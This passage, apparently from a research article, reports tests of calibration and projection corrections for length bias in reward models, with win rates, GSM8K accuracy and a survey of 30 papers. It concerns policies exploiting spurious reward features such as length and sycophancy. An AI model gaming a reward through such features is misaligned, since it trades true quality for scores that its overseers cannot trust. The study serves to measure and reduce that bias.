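After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, all five models favored longer answers after the same procedure, and the accuracy of the answers selected by the AllenAI model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. Calibration sometimes helped, slightly raising the win rate for two models on AlpacaEval. The strength of the correction can be adjusted, but Lamparth and colleagues used one setting for every reward model, as the original implementation did.

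The projection from *One Bias After Another* did better on four of the five reward models. Three of the researchers had helped develop this method, but they also report that it failed on the AllenAI model. It brought that model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero, yet the win rate still fell to 46.2 percent, the lowest in the table. The Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters improved slightly after calibration, even though it acquired the strongest preference for short answers. Even the within-prompt correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction selects better answers.

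### What published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests of calibration and projection. Twelve others reported an improvement in the optimized policy but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true quality changed. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence, though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.

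The survey shows that measurements are missing, so some of these methods may have removed length bias without causing another problem. The standard is demanding, because a policy's average confidence or use of lists will rarely stay exactly the same after retraining. Lamparth and colleagues therefore allow for a margin of error when they apply it to real data. They recommend testing each correction with at least two reference policies, using either best-of-n or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside true quality.
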